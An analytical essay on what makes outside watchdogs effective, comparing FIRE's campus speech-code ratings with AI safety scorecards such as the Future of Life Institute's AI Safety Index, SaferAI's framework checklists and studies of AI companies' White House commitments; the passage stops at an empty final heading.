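# What makes watchdogs that score institutions against their own commitments effective

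## What these watchdogs do and how a score could change a policy

A watchdog is an outside body that publishes scores or findings on whether institutions, such as universities, companies and AI developers, meet stated commitments or standards. It cannot order anyone to do anything, so its influence depends on how people inside or outside the institution react to what it publishes.

In August 2016 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which rates American colleges on their speech rules, criticised Northwestern State University in Louisiana for its demonstration policy. According to FIRE's *Speech Code of the Month* (2016), students had to apply at least 24 to 48 hours before a protest and could hold one only in a single two-hour slot every seven days, at one of three campus locations. FIRE had already lowered the university to a "red light", its worst rating. By the dates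 on FIRE's *Northwestern State University* page, the criticism appeared on 24 August, and two days later FIRE announced that the university had rewritten the policy. According to FIRE's *Northwestern State Improves Speech Code Rating by Quickly Revising Problematic Policy*, the new policy had no time limit, asked for notice only "when practical and possible", and turned the three compulsory zones into "preferred areas". FIRE raised the university's rating to yellow.

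The Washington Times (2016) reported that the university's president, Jim Henderson, said nobody had enforced the old rule for nearly two years and that the new one "reflects our current and historic practice". That is hard to reconcile with FIRE's account, which had described the policy as new. If Henderson was right, the revision had no immediate effect on students, though it did remove a rule that a later administrator could have enforced. The policy in FIRE's *Student Handbook* entry for the university keeps the softer wording. It still has three "preferred locations" and only "requests" notice, and it still earns a yellow light.

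### Who keeps score, and of what

A commitment is an institution's public statement that it will do, or refrain from doing, something. Some watchdogs use an own-promise standard, judging an institution only by what it has promised. Others use a fixed standard, applying the same external criteria to every institution regardless of its promises. Researchers usually break the question into indicators, which are single questions they answer from evidence, and mark each one using a rubric, the written rules for what evidence earns what mark. Henderson's remark depends on the distinction between written policy (what is in an institution's documents) and practice (what it does).

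FIRE judges colleges' written policies against the First Amendment, which legally binds public universities. Most private ones promise their students similar protections. According to FIRE's *Spotlight on Speech Codes 2025* (2025), a college gets a red light if at least one policy clearly and substantially restricts speech, a yellow light if the restrictions are vaguer or narrower, and a green light if its written policies pose no serious threat to speech. In its latest count, FIRE (2026) rated 76 colleges green, 342 yellow and 65 red.

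Ranking Digital Rights scores internet and telecommunications companies on what they disclose about users' privacy and free expression. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, Rebecca MacKinnon, a writer on internet freedom, founded the project in 2013, and it published its first index in 2015. The project joined the Alliance, a corporate accountability group, in 2024 and has since left. In 2011, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, started a simpler scorecard called "Who Has Your Back", which gave technology companies stars for practices such as telling users when a government asked for their data.

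Pledge trackers monitor commitments that have target dates. The Net Zero Tracker, which several climate research groups run, records the emissions targets of countries, cities and large companies. EggTrack, from the charity Compassion in World Farming, follows food companies that have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a given year.

The AI scorecards are newer. In the largest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit, watches AI companies' policy pages for changes and has scored companies on the promises they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. SaferAI, based in France, rates how well developers manage risk. AI Lab Watch is a website where one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, graded the leading developers against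 his own list of what they should do. Much of this work concerns safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for what they will do when a model reaches set thresholds.

### The routes from score to change

Embarrassing an institution over its inconsistency is the route with the longest history. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called it "accountability politics" in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study of international campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. They meant the effort to hold powerful actors to policies or principles they have already endorsed. A government signs a declaration, perhaps because signing seems to demand little. Activists then gather evidence on what it does and publicise the gap between its conduct and the declaration, and the government may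 narrow that gap to save face. One of their examples is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Soviet Union accepted its human rights language as part of a larger bargain over borders and security, and within a year dissidents in Moscow had formed a group to report on compliance.

A critic who holds an institution to its own commitments does not have to win an argument about values, because the institution has already accepted them. But the commitment must be specific enough for a reader to see the breach, the evidence must survive a denial, and the institution must want the good opinion of some audience. Keck and Sikkink thought the most susceptible governments were those that aspired to belong to a community of respectable states. An institution can also remove an inconsistency through a retreat, which means weakening, reinterpreting or withdrawing a commitment it had made. The Future of Life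 Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds.

Rivalry with peers can motivate a company even if it has made no promises. A company that has never mentioned privacy may still dislike ranking tenth. For this to work, the watchdog has to ask every company the same questions and repeat the assessment at intervals, so that each company can see its position change. The companies must also see one another as competitors for something that reputation affects, such as customers or recruits, and the next step up has to look attainable. Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Theory of Change* refers to "high but achievable standards". The AI Safety Index also lists ways each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort", although its first recommendation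 to xAI, building a substantial safety team, would take more than that. Between the two latest editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. This shows that the ranking can register change, but it is not evidence that either company was paying attention to the ranking.

A poor score can also strengthen people inside the institution who already wanted change. In May 2018 Todd Proebsting, a professor at the University of Arizona, asked the university to look at the policies behind its yellow light. The equity office rewrote an unclear harassment policy, a university lawyer revised the last offending rule in August, and the rating went to green, according to the university's BIO5 Institute. Before Louisiana Tech had a green light, a student organiser there told the Washington Examiner that his group's goal was "fixing the technicalities that FIRE's asking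 for". Administrators can use a rating this way too. In The College Fix's *Tired of getting dinged by FIRE*, a Louisiana Tech spokesperson says that the head of the University of Louisiana system contacted FIRE to ask why eight of its nine campuses had yellow or red lights. FIRE sent Tech a memorandum on its policies, and the university's general counsel worked through the revisions with FIRE's staff. FIRE's *Louisiana Tech earns top rating for free speech* (2024) counts a dozen restrictive policies.

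The system head was Jim Henderson, who had answered FIRE at Northwestern State and by 2024 was Louisiana Tech's president. So two of FIRE's Louisiana successes involve the same receptive executive, and a less sympathetic president might have ignored the same memorandum. Insiders need detail from a watchdog. A lawyer can act on a finding that identifies the clause and explains the objection, but would have to guess at both from a bare grade. Insiders also need enough standing to get the matter considered, and a remedy easy enough to adopt that nobody senior will fight it.

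Finally, a score may lead someone else to put pressure on the institution: a court, a regulator, a buyer, an investor, or staff who threaten to leave. In its theory of change, Ranking Digital Rights expects investors to use its index in due diligence, policymakers to draw on it for regulation, activists to build campaigns on it, and journalists to report all of this to the public. Whoever applies the pressure must have something the institution needs, know about the score and trust it, and have an occasion to use it. If they are powerful enough, it can be hard to see what the watchdog contributed. Ryan Ansloan of FIRE told The College Fix that federal pressure, "when it is fully brought to bear on a campus", probably outweighs any other.

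### The disclosure cycle

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, examines why published information so often has no such consequences for the organisation it describes. The book studies eight American policies that compel organisations to publish facts about themselves, including restaurant hygiene grades, nutrition labels and reports of toxic emissions. It describes a cycle in which an organisation discloses something and some users (shoppers, investors, neighbours) behave differently as a result. The organisation then notices, works out the reason, and changes its product or conduct. If users ignore the information, the organisation has no response to act on. Even if they respond, the policy can miss its aim. For example, a shopper who reads the label and swaps sugary biscuits for fatty ones has changed her behaviour without improving her health.

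Users will act on information only if it matters to something they want, fits the way they already make decisions, and is easy to grasp. The same conditions then apply to managers, who must care about the users' reaction, have a way to learn of it, and interpret it correctly. If shoppers buy less of a cereal because they have read its sugar content, but the maker blames a competitor's advertising, the maker will try to fix the wrong problem.

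Only two of the eight policies, corporate financial reporting and Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, did well on both sides. Since 1998, restaurants in the county have had to post a grade from A to C in the window, so diners see it when choosing where to eat and owners see the effect on their takings. The book also credits the grades with a fall in hospital admissions, but Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and traced the fall to an earlier salmonella outbreak. At the other extreme, the law on plant closures requires sixty days' notice, but by then the employer has long since made the decision.

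Mortgage disclosure is the closest parallel to the work of a watchdog. Few borrowers ever looked at the lending data that American banks had to publish, but community groups used it to show patterns of racial discrimination and to press banks for better terms. Bank executives gave the matter little thought in ordinary business but became very attentive when they wanted to merge with another bank, because they then had to satisfy community lending rules. The data was always available, but the groups had leverage only at particular moments, and a watchdog that publishes on a fixed annual date may miss them.

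Watchdogs lack the penalties these policies had for failing to report or reporting falsely, and a company can leave a watchdog's questionnaire unanswered. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), in *Transparency Policies*, treat substantial penalties of this kind as essential to any successful system. Transparency Policy Project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the same research programme, acknowledges that many private rating systems thrive but says they often give people too little information to choose well, since only government can require disclosure.

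Watchdogs that grade documents ask for changes that are easy to make. Car makers could not respond quickly to poor rollover ratings because a new design took three or four years, whereas Northwestern State rewrote its policy in two days. A score is therefore most likely to have a visible effect on a written rule, but the ease of rewriting is also a reason to ask how much the change required of the institution. Managers also sometimes act before users do because they are concerned about their reputation. If a company repairs a policy while the watchdog is still drafting its questions, a comparison of scores before and after publication will miss the effect.

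### Four outcomes that pass for impact

Press coverage is the easiest outcome to get and count. The Future of Life Institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *Nature* among the outlets that featured its December 2025 edition. Such coverage matters whenever a score needs an audience to change a policy, but it shows only that journalists were interested.

A reply shows that the institution noticed the criticism. McNeese State University in Louisiana had held a red light rating from FIRE every year since 2009. When the university responded to FIRE's criticism, FIRE said it was "encouraged", according to The College Fix's *After negative grade from watchdog group, university is rewriting speech policy*. At that point, FIRE could still only hope for revisions to the speech policy.

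A documented policy change is a dated change in an institution's written rules or disclosures that anyone can check by comparing versions. It is the strongest evidence most watchdogs can offer, though the changes vary widely in size. Middle Tennessee State University earned its green light rating for free speech partly by deleting a ban on "offensive language" from its rules on amplified sound and clarifying that students may send "annoying" emails. Its president called the revisions "relatively minor", according to MTSU News' *MTSU earns free speech green light rating* (2024).

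A rating upgrade should not by itself be counted as a reform, because the institution may not have changed anything. When FIRE moved Chapman University in California from red to yellow, the dean of students told the student newspaper, The Panther, "We have done nothing different" (*‘Something we're going to be looking at closer’*). He attributed the earlier rating more to preamble language around the policy than to the policy itself.

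Most people care mainly about changes in practice, which documents alone cannot establish. FIRE's speech code ratings deliberately leave out how a university applies its rules, and Ranking Digital Rights suggests that other researchers use its data as a starting point for testing whether companies follow their stated policies. Keck and Sikkink similarly distinguished five kinds of influence on governments: getting an issue onto the agenda, and changing what officials say, the procedures they follow, the policies they adopt and, last, how the state behaves. They argued that policy change was more likely where the earlier kinds of influence had already occurred.

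None of these outcomes proves that a score caused the change. By 2025 more than a dozen colleges had substantially revised or abolished their systems for reporting "biased" speech, as FIRE had urged for over a decade. FIRE listed lawsuits, scrutiny from elected officials, and pressure from students, alumni and trustees alongside its own advocacy, and concluded that there was "no single reason" for the shift.

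## Deciding which promises to score

A watchdog has to choose which promises to score, because colleges and companies make more promises than an outsider could check and word many of them so loosely that no conduct would breach them.

### Five tests for a promise

A promise is worth scoring if it is specific, has a date, is within the institution's control, can be checked by outsiders, and would matter if the institution kept it.

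A promise is specific enough to score when two people with the same evidence would agree on whether the institution had kept it. Many promises are too vague for that. In 2023, seven AI companies made commitments to the White House that included attacking their own models to find dangerous weaknesses. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not explain how the results would affect release decisions. A company could therefore run the tests, ignore the results, and still meet the commitment.

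An institution can't be late on a promise that has no deadline. The deadline can be an event instead of a calendar date; for example, a promise to test every model before release falls due at each release.

Promises that depend on other people are hard to score because the institution doesn't fully control whether they are kept. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, a pause would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Neither company can break that promise while its rivals carry on. The proposals also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

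Whether outsiders can check a promise depends largely on what institutions disclose. The Future of Life Institute does not assess how much companies spend to protect their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely publish this information. For a similar reason, FIRE bases its speech code ratings on written policies, which are available for every college, and leaves out incidents of censorship. Reporters are much more likely to cover an act of censorship at Harvard than the same act at a small public university, so a rating based on incidents would partly measure press coverage.

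The last test often conflicts with the fourth, because the promises that are easiest to check may be the least important. Plymouth State University in New Hampshire had held a green light from FIRE for its written policies since 2014, but FIRE put it on a 2019 list of the worst colleges for free speech for restricting what faculty could say. Among AI companies, the easiest promise to verify is a promise to publish a document, but that document can commit the company to very little. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 summit in Seoul, and scoring them on publication alone would have given all twelve full marks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) instead examined what each framework committed its company to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from established principles of risk management.

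A watchdog can work around some of these faults. If a promise has no date, the watchdog can ask the institution for one and publish the answer. If the evidence is secret, the watchdog can score whether the institution has disclosed enough for anyone to judge. It has no similar remedy for a promise that depends on a rival's behaviour, and if it scores one, it will end up arguing about the rival.

### The institution's own promises or a fixed standard

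Scoring institutions against their own promises spares the watchdog an argument about values, but its main weakness is that it favours those who promise little. Anthropic has published a detailed safety framework and has since weakened its pledge to pause. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published no framework. If a watchdog judged each company only by its own framework, it would record Anthropic's weakened pledge but have no commitments to hold DeepSeek to. The Future of Life Institute, which puts the same questions to both, gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework and DeepSeek an F. Those grades are more useful to anyone who wants to know which company has planned for dangerous capabilities.

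Ranking institutions is also difficult when each is scored against its own promises, because those promises differ. And if a watchdog counts only broken promises, institutions may learn to promise less.

A fixed standard avoids these problems, but an institution can reject it. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The Institute organised that statement itself. A company that thinks the ban is bad policy gets no credit on this indicator, and it can fairly reply that it has broken no promise and merely disagrees with the Institute.

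A standard can also suit one country better than another. The Future of Life Institute gives its graders a summary of Chinese laws and technical standards so that they do not judge Chinese companies by American and European expectations about voluntary commitments and public documents. Even so, in its recommendations to the Chinese developer Z.ai, the institute describes complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. Z.ai might answer that a company in its position is supposed to follow the regulator.

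An institution has weaker grounds for this kind of objection if the law, or something it has signed, already binds it to the standard.

### How FIRE combines the two

Public universities cannot decline FIRE's standard, because the First Amendment binds them, as part of the state, whether or not their handbooks mention free speech. Much of the standard's detail comes from court decisions. Adams State University, a public institution in Colorado, defined sexual harassment as "unwelcome conduct", including spoken words, of a sexual nature or based on a person's sex. FIRE's *Spotlight on Speech Codes 2024* (2024) contrasts this with the Supreme Court's 1999 test for harassment between students, under which the conduct must be so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it effectively denies the victim equal access to education. An administrator who wants to keep the wider definition therefore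 has to explain why the court's test should not apply. The case was about when a school is liable for failing to stop harassment, so a university's lawyer could argue that the university may prohibit more than the test covers.

The First Amendment does not bind private universities, so FIRE relies on their written promises of free speech. In 2025 its database covered 377 public and 113 private institutions, and it rated both with the same red, yellow and green lights. A yellow light can mean either that a policy is vague enough for administrators to use it too easily against protected speech, or that it clearly restricts a fairly narrow kind of speech. A college gets a red light for a seriously restrictive rule or for keeping its speech policies behind a university login.

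FIRE rates a college by its worst policy alone. It says Delaware State University, which had a red light in both the 2024 and 2025 reports, banned people using the university's computers or network from causing "offense to others" or "embarrassment" to the university.

FIRE gives a separate "Warning" rating to colleges that clearly and consistently state that they place other values above freedom of speech. Eight institutions had this rating in 2025, six of them private and two of them public military academies. The rating addresses the main weakness of scoring colleges against their own promises. A religious college that openly puts its doctrine first does not get a red light for breaking a promise it never made, but it does not get a green light for making no promise either, and applicants can see that it puts other values first.

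This approach is harder to justify for private colleges that make only a general promise. A college may have written only that it values open inquiry, yet FIRE measures its rules against protections designed to limit the state. In 2025 more than 28 percent of private colleges had a red light, compared with 10.6 percent of public ones. A private college could object that it never promised to allow everything a public university must allow. It can avoid being held to that standard by saying so plainly in its policies and accepting the Warning, but few colleges would want applicants to see that.

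### The AI Safety Index as a hybrid

AI companies have no equivalent of the First Amendment, and the Future of Life Institute's index uses a mix of 37 indicators. Some concern a company's promises, many apply an outside standard, and others record how the company's models behave in tests. The table sorts a sample of them by type.

| Kind of question | Indicator | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
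| Promise-keeping | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Whether the company has followed the pledges made at Seoul in 2024 to develop a safety framework |
| Outside standard | Human Uplift Trials | Whether the company runs controlled experiments on how far its AI helps people cause harm |
| Outside standard | Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis | How the company's policy compares with international best practice |
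| Outside standard | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Whether the company has signed the code |
| Outside standard | Survey Engagement | Whether the company completed the Institute's own questionnaire |
| Measured behaviour | HELM Safety Benchmark | How models score on robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour |
| Measured behaviour | Center for AI Safety Benchmarks | Whether models refuse appropriately and stay honest under pressure |

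Some indicators are hard to sort. The indicator on serious incidents, for example, covers both what a company has said it will report and what it has reported. Signing the EU code is itself a promise, but the indicator gives credit for signing and does not test whether the company keeps the promise. The four indicators on safety frameworks, which the Institute took from SaferAI, likewise assess how good a company's promises are.

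Promise-keeping is a small part of the list of indicators but a larger part of the comments, where the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and makes a similar request of Google DeepMind. The graders decide how much weight each indicator deserves, so they can take a broken promise into account. But a reader cannot tell whether an overall D reflects broken promises, low ambition or poor model behavior. If the Institute published a separate result for promise-keeping, a company that disputed the outside standards would still have to answer for its own record.

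### Three AI promises put through the tests

In July 2023, OpenAI made one of the best-known promises in the field. It announced a team to work on "superalignment", meaning methods for keeping AI systems much more capable than people in line with human intentions, and said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over the next four years. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, although people often describe it as a fifth of everything the company would later own. Despite the precise percentage, the wording does not settle whether OpenAI had to use the computing power evenly over the four years or could leave most of it to the final year.

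The promise was entirely within OpenAI's control, and it would have mattered, since computing power is among the scarcest resources in AI research. But outsiders could not check it, because they would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much it then used for alignment, and which projects it counted as alignment. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that the team had never received close to 20 percent.

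That is good evidence that the team did not get what it expected, but a watchdog could not calculate a percentage from it. The four-year period also runs until July 2027, counting from the announcement, and OpenAI could say that work by other teams counts. A watchdog could fairly mark the pledge "no public evidence of compliance" now and ask OpenAI for the two totals. If OpenAI had still not supplied them by July 2027, the watchdog could mark the pledge "unsubstantiated". Calling it broken would require internal records or testimony from people who had seen them.

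Safety frameworks also contain promises that take effect when a model becomes capable of something dangerous. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in early 2025, the company had to apply stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards covered misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The promise was nontrivial and within Anthropic's control, and it named the safeguards.

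It is hard to tell when the promise has fallen due. "Significantly help" is a matter of judgement, and the company that wants to sell the model makes that judgement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and said it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold. If it had decided that the model fell below the threshold and released it without the safeguards, outsiders would have had little evidence to challenge that decision. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. It criticises xAI on a more basic point, that no procedure connects the crossing of a threshold to a decision about deployment, so the thresholds do not bind the company to anything.

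A watchdog can score part of such a promise on the day of each release. It needs a saved copy of the framework as it stood that day and the model's system card, the document in which the developer reports its tests. With these it can check whether the company tested for the named capability, stated a conclusion about the threshold, and described the safeguards it had promised. Outside testers with access to the model have to judge whether the conclusion was right and whether the safeguards work. Without their results, the watchdog should leave those marks blank, because a complete system card is evidence of good reporting but only weak evidence of safety.

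The most recent of the three promises is the simplest to score. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page text describes four layers of oversight for the most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

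As signed, it failed the test of having a date, so no company could be late in carrying it out. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

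Some of these promises are much easier for an outsider to score than others. A company can keep the roadmap promise only by announcing something, so there will be public evidence if it has. The internal standards could exist without anyone outside seeing them. The board meeting promise is almost impossible to score as broken, because a company that never holds the meeting can still say it aimed to.

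The promise to hire an auditor falls between these. From 1 January 2027, a watchdog can ask a yes-or-no question: whether each of the six companies has an external auditor under contract. An announcement naming the auditor or confirmation from the auditor would be enough for a yes. A company that says nothing should be marked "unconfirmed", since it may have an undisclosed contract.

Hiring an auditor is a small step, however, and Stan notes that there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work. The scope of that work is also uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, whereas Mascellino says they are to assess whether the companies' controls work. An auditor might do the first by testing a model, but the second requires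 access to a company's procedures and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits cover the whole organisation, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. It also proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to show what a given audit can and cannot conclude. The accord's signatories could all meet the hiring deadline while contracting for audits at quite different levels.

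A watchdog would do best to score the hiring strictly against what the companies promised, and to score the scope, independence and publication of the audits separately against a fixed standard. To assess independence, it could build on the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, which already asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial ties to them, have a role in their governance, or depend commercially on their business.

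## Writing the criteria and computing the grade

After choosing a promise, a watchdog has to decide what evidence would show that an institution kept it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the very loosely worded commitments of 16 companies: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

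The White House text was three pages long and contained eight commitments. Companies would test models by attacking them, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and images. They would also publish reports on their models, study harms to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The text did not define what counted as keeping any of these commitments, and the White House created no way to check.

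### From a vague sentence to a mark

Wang and colleagues first split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, keeping the White House's wording. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether a company stores its weights securely, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to people "whose job function requires it".

They then wrote a criterion for each indicator. A company earned the mark for access only if its controls applied specifically to the weights, so restrictions on data or code did not count.

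They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024 as evidence, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They read each company's main documents, ran a standard query for every company and indicator through the AI search service Perplexity, and checked the pages it found.

Two of the four authors independently gave every company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, supporting each score with a source and a quotation. OpenAI got a 1 for restricting access to weights because it described an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic got a 0 because its policy mentioned tools for managing access but did not specifically say they restricted access to weights. When the two scorers differed, all four authors discussed the score and settled it. A company's grade was the share of the 30 points it earned, so OpenAI's 25 points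 came to 83 percent.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 75.6 percent. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Companies earned about half of all the marks, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers did much better than chance but still differed on 117 marks, largely because the commitments were ambiguous and some companies disclosed much more detail than others. They refined the criteria as disagreements came up, which made the final marks more consistent but meant they settled some criteria after seeing the evidence.

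Splitting a sentence into indicators can also change what it requires. The White House text lets a company either set up a bounty scheme for reports of unsafe behaviour or add its AI systems to an existing scheme. Wang and colleagues made each alternative a separate indicator. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each satisfied one and got half marks, although on a literal reading each had kept the promise. If either option had earned full marks, the average for this commitment would have been 50 percent instead of 34.

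The wording is loose in other ways too. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch as saying that even a bounty scheme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". It also reported that OpenAI's scheme excluded issues with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both marks, partly because they understood that the scheme covered them. They published a reason and a source for every mark, so OpenAI's critics can at least check and dispute the basis for these.

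### What a low score shows

OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The average was 52 percent. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent.

A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public statement from the company, which does not show that it left its weights unprotected. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a full account of security measures could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made these promises publicly and say they support transparency, and that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. That is a good argument for asking companies to publish more,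 but a company that does not disclose its security measures may still have kept its promise. A zero should therefore be reported as "no public evidence of compliance", the verdict given to OpenAI's computing pledge.

High scores have a similar weakness, because the scorers had to take companies at their word. They also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta earned the mark for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although the scorers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

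The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Members may have better practices, or they may have more staff to write about them. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring, because the scorers accepted membership as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information, which together are worth almost seven percentage points.

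Some commitments did not apply to every company. Anthropic and Nvidia received all four marks for watermarking because their flagship models did not produce audio or images. Without those four indicators, Nvidia's score would fall from 50 to 42 percent.

The scoring of Palantir shows how much such a choice can matter. The study's summary counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero on weight security, which gives the average of 17 percent. The detailed results give it all three marks by default, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models, which raises the average to 22.9 percent. A scorer can avoid both distortions by recording "not applicable" and leaving the indicator out of that company's total, which would make the average 18 percent.

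### Grades from a panel of experts

The AI Safety Index of July 2026 relies much more on judgement. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its 37 indicators up to 3 June, partly through a survey. Seven reviewers, most of them academics who work on machine learning or AI governance, then graded the nine companies. The Institute matched domains to the reviewers' expertise, so not all of them graded every domain.

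A reviewer gave each company one letter grade for a whole domain, based on an absolute standard rather than a comparison with the other companies. The factors within a domain had no fixed weights, so one reviewer could grade Current Harms mainly on models' safety benchmark results and another mainly on military use.

The Institute converts letters to numbers on the American college scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, with a plus or minus worth about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score and then averages the six domain scores. This gives every domain the same weight, so the four indicators in Existential Safety together count as much as the ten in Information Sharing. The Future of Life Institute published these grades:

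| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
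| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

A reader who tries to reproduce Anthropic's overall score from its six letters gets a different answer:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66, but the difference need not be a mistake. If the Institute averages domain scores before rounding them to letters, a reader who starts from the letters can get a different result. A domain score of 2.6, for example, would appear as a C+ and enter the reader's calculation as 2.3.

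The same calculation gives a figure that is too low for all nine companies. This suggests that the Institute rounds down, so a company keeps a letter grade until its score reaches the next boundary. If it rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B- overall and xAI a D- instead of an F. The Institute's report is inconsistent on this point, because it gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

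### SaferAI's checklists

SaferAI supplied much of the Institute's evidence on safety frameworks as well as the indicators, but the Institute's own reviewers did the grading. SaferAI's method is far more detailed. Stelling and colleagues sort their 65 criteria into four equally weighted dimensions:

- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, including ones nobody has yet described.
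- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would trigger stronger safeguards.
- **Risk treatment:** what the safeguards are, and how the company checks that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what the company tells outsiders.

Each criterion has a checklist. For the risk tolerance criterion, a company must state the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. It can also express this limit by describing a scenario. Scorers choose one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A company that says it "may consider" a step gets a lower mark than one that says it "will" take it.

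Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, the median was 18 and Cohere came last with 8. SaferAI deliberately set a demanding standard, deriving it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. To answer the possible objection that no company could meet it yet, Stelling and colleagues combined the best marks that any company had earned on each criterion. A company that adopted all the practices behind those marks would score 51 percent.

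Anthropic's 34 percent and the B- that the Institute's panel gave its safety framework are not directly comparable, because the two grades use different standards and the panel judged a later version of the policy. The rankings also differ. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta described more explicit threat scenarios and Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary phrases, while the Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

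A checklist records whether a company has described a process, not whether the process is any good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well even if it set a danger threshold too high, or promised an audit and chose an auditor without the necessary expertise. An expert reviewer has a better chance of noticing these flaws.

The earlier *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposed a compromise between checklists and open judgement, with seven broad criteria, 21 indicators and six grades. Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion such as "robustness" names a desirable quality but doesn't specify which practices would satisfy it. A company that wants to improve its grade can add a missing item to a policy more easily than it can make the policy more "robust".

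### Three ways of combining marks

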